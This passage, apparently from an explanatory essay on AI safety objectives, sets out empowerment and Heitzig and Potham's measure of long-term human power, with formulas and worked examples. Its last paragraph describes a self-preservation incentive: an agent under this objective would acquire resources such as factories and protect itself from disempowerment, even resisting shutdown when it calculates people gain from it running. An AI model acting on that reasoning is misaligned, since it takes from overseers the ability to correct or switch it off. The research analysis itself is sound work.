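Nayebi also considers an attacker who can modify the agent. No general procedure can determine whether a modified agent will ever stop being correctable, but designers can check this over a fixed number of steps.

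### Giving people more power

Designers could also have the agent protect people's power directly. The oldest formal measure of that power is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, meaning the most information their choice of action can carry about the outcome. Someone with four buttons that reliably lead to four different outcomes has two bits of empowerment. If every button leads to the same outcome, or to a random one, they have none.

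Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham object that this measure doesn't refer to goals and ignores what people know. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person can reach, giving more weight to those they can reach reliably. A goal, g, is a set of states that the person might want the world to be in, and V(s,g) is the probability that they get there from state s if they try. Their power in bits is

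W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s,g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, and usually 2. Imagine a person who can choose which of two coins to toss, with different prizes for the four possible results. Channel capacity gives them one bit, for the choice of coin. With ζ = 2 their power is zero bits, because they have only a half chance of getting any particular prize.

People's knowledge makes a bigger difference. A panel of 1,024 buttons, each leading to a different outcome, gives its user ten bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons are labelled. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, a user who knows what the buttons do has ten bits of power. A user who has to press at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching any given goal, which gives them minus ten bits. An agent that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to label the buttons.

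When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people, they give much more weight to those who have little. In the simplest case, the agent tries to minimise the sum of 1/2^W across people. If two people can each reliably reach two goals, the sum is 1. If one could reliably reach a million goals and the other only one, the sum would be slightly higher, so the agent would prefer the equal arrangement. To reduce the risks of over-optimisation, the agent picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one.

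Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this from axioms. One requires that a person's power increases when an already likely goal becomes more likely at the expense of a less likely one, which is why ζ has to be greater than 1. Another requires that some losses of power for one person can't be made up by any gain for someone else who was equally powerful. They describe the resulting measure of a single goal as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. It differs from AUP mainly in measuring what people can do.

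This helps with several of the hard cases. Taking the neighbour's machine reduces the number of goals she can reach, while building one from scrap doesn't. A pandemic would reduce the power of everyone in the town, so the designers wouldn't have to add a goal about the town's health, although the agent would still have to predict the escape. The measure also handles Turner's example of the occupied settlement, because Heitzig and Potham calculate what people can achieve given what the agent will actually do. Help the agent could give but won't doesn't count.

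However, the agent needs a lot of information about people. It needs a list of goals that people might have, but not information about what anyone actually wants, which Heitzig and Potham think is too changeable and uncertain to learn. It also needs a model of how each person would behave if they had each goal. In the 2025 version, this model combines habit with imperfect reasoning and includes people's beliefs about one another and their social norms. Finally, the agent needs information about which parts of its world are people, a requirement that AUP was designed to avoid.

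Errors in this model would directly affect the agent's behaviour. If the model underestimated how well people could use a tool, the agent would place little value on letting them keep it. The list of goals also matters. If it contained a thousand goals about the colour of a vase and only one about being healthy, the agent might prioritise the vase's colour over health.

Neither version of the objective has a term for the agent's own power. An agent that could give people more options by acquiring factories would have a reason to acquire them, without the penalty that AUP would impose. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to follow orders and accept correction, because people can achieve more with an agent that does. They also expect it to protect itself from harm and disempowerment, which they consider a desirable incentive. These two expectations conflict when people want to switch off an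 agent that calculates they could better reach their goals with it running. The 2026 paper works through stylised situations and leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper.
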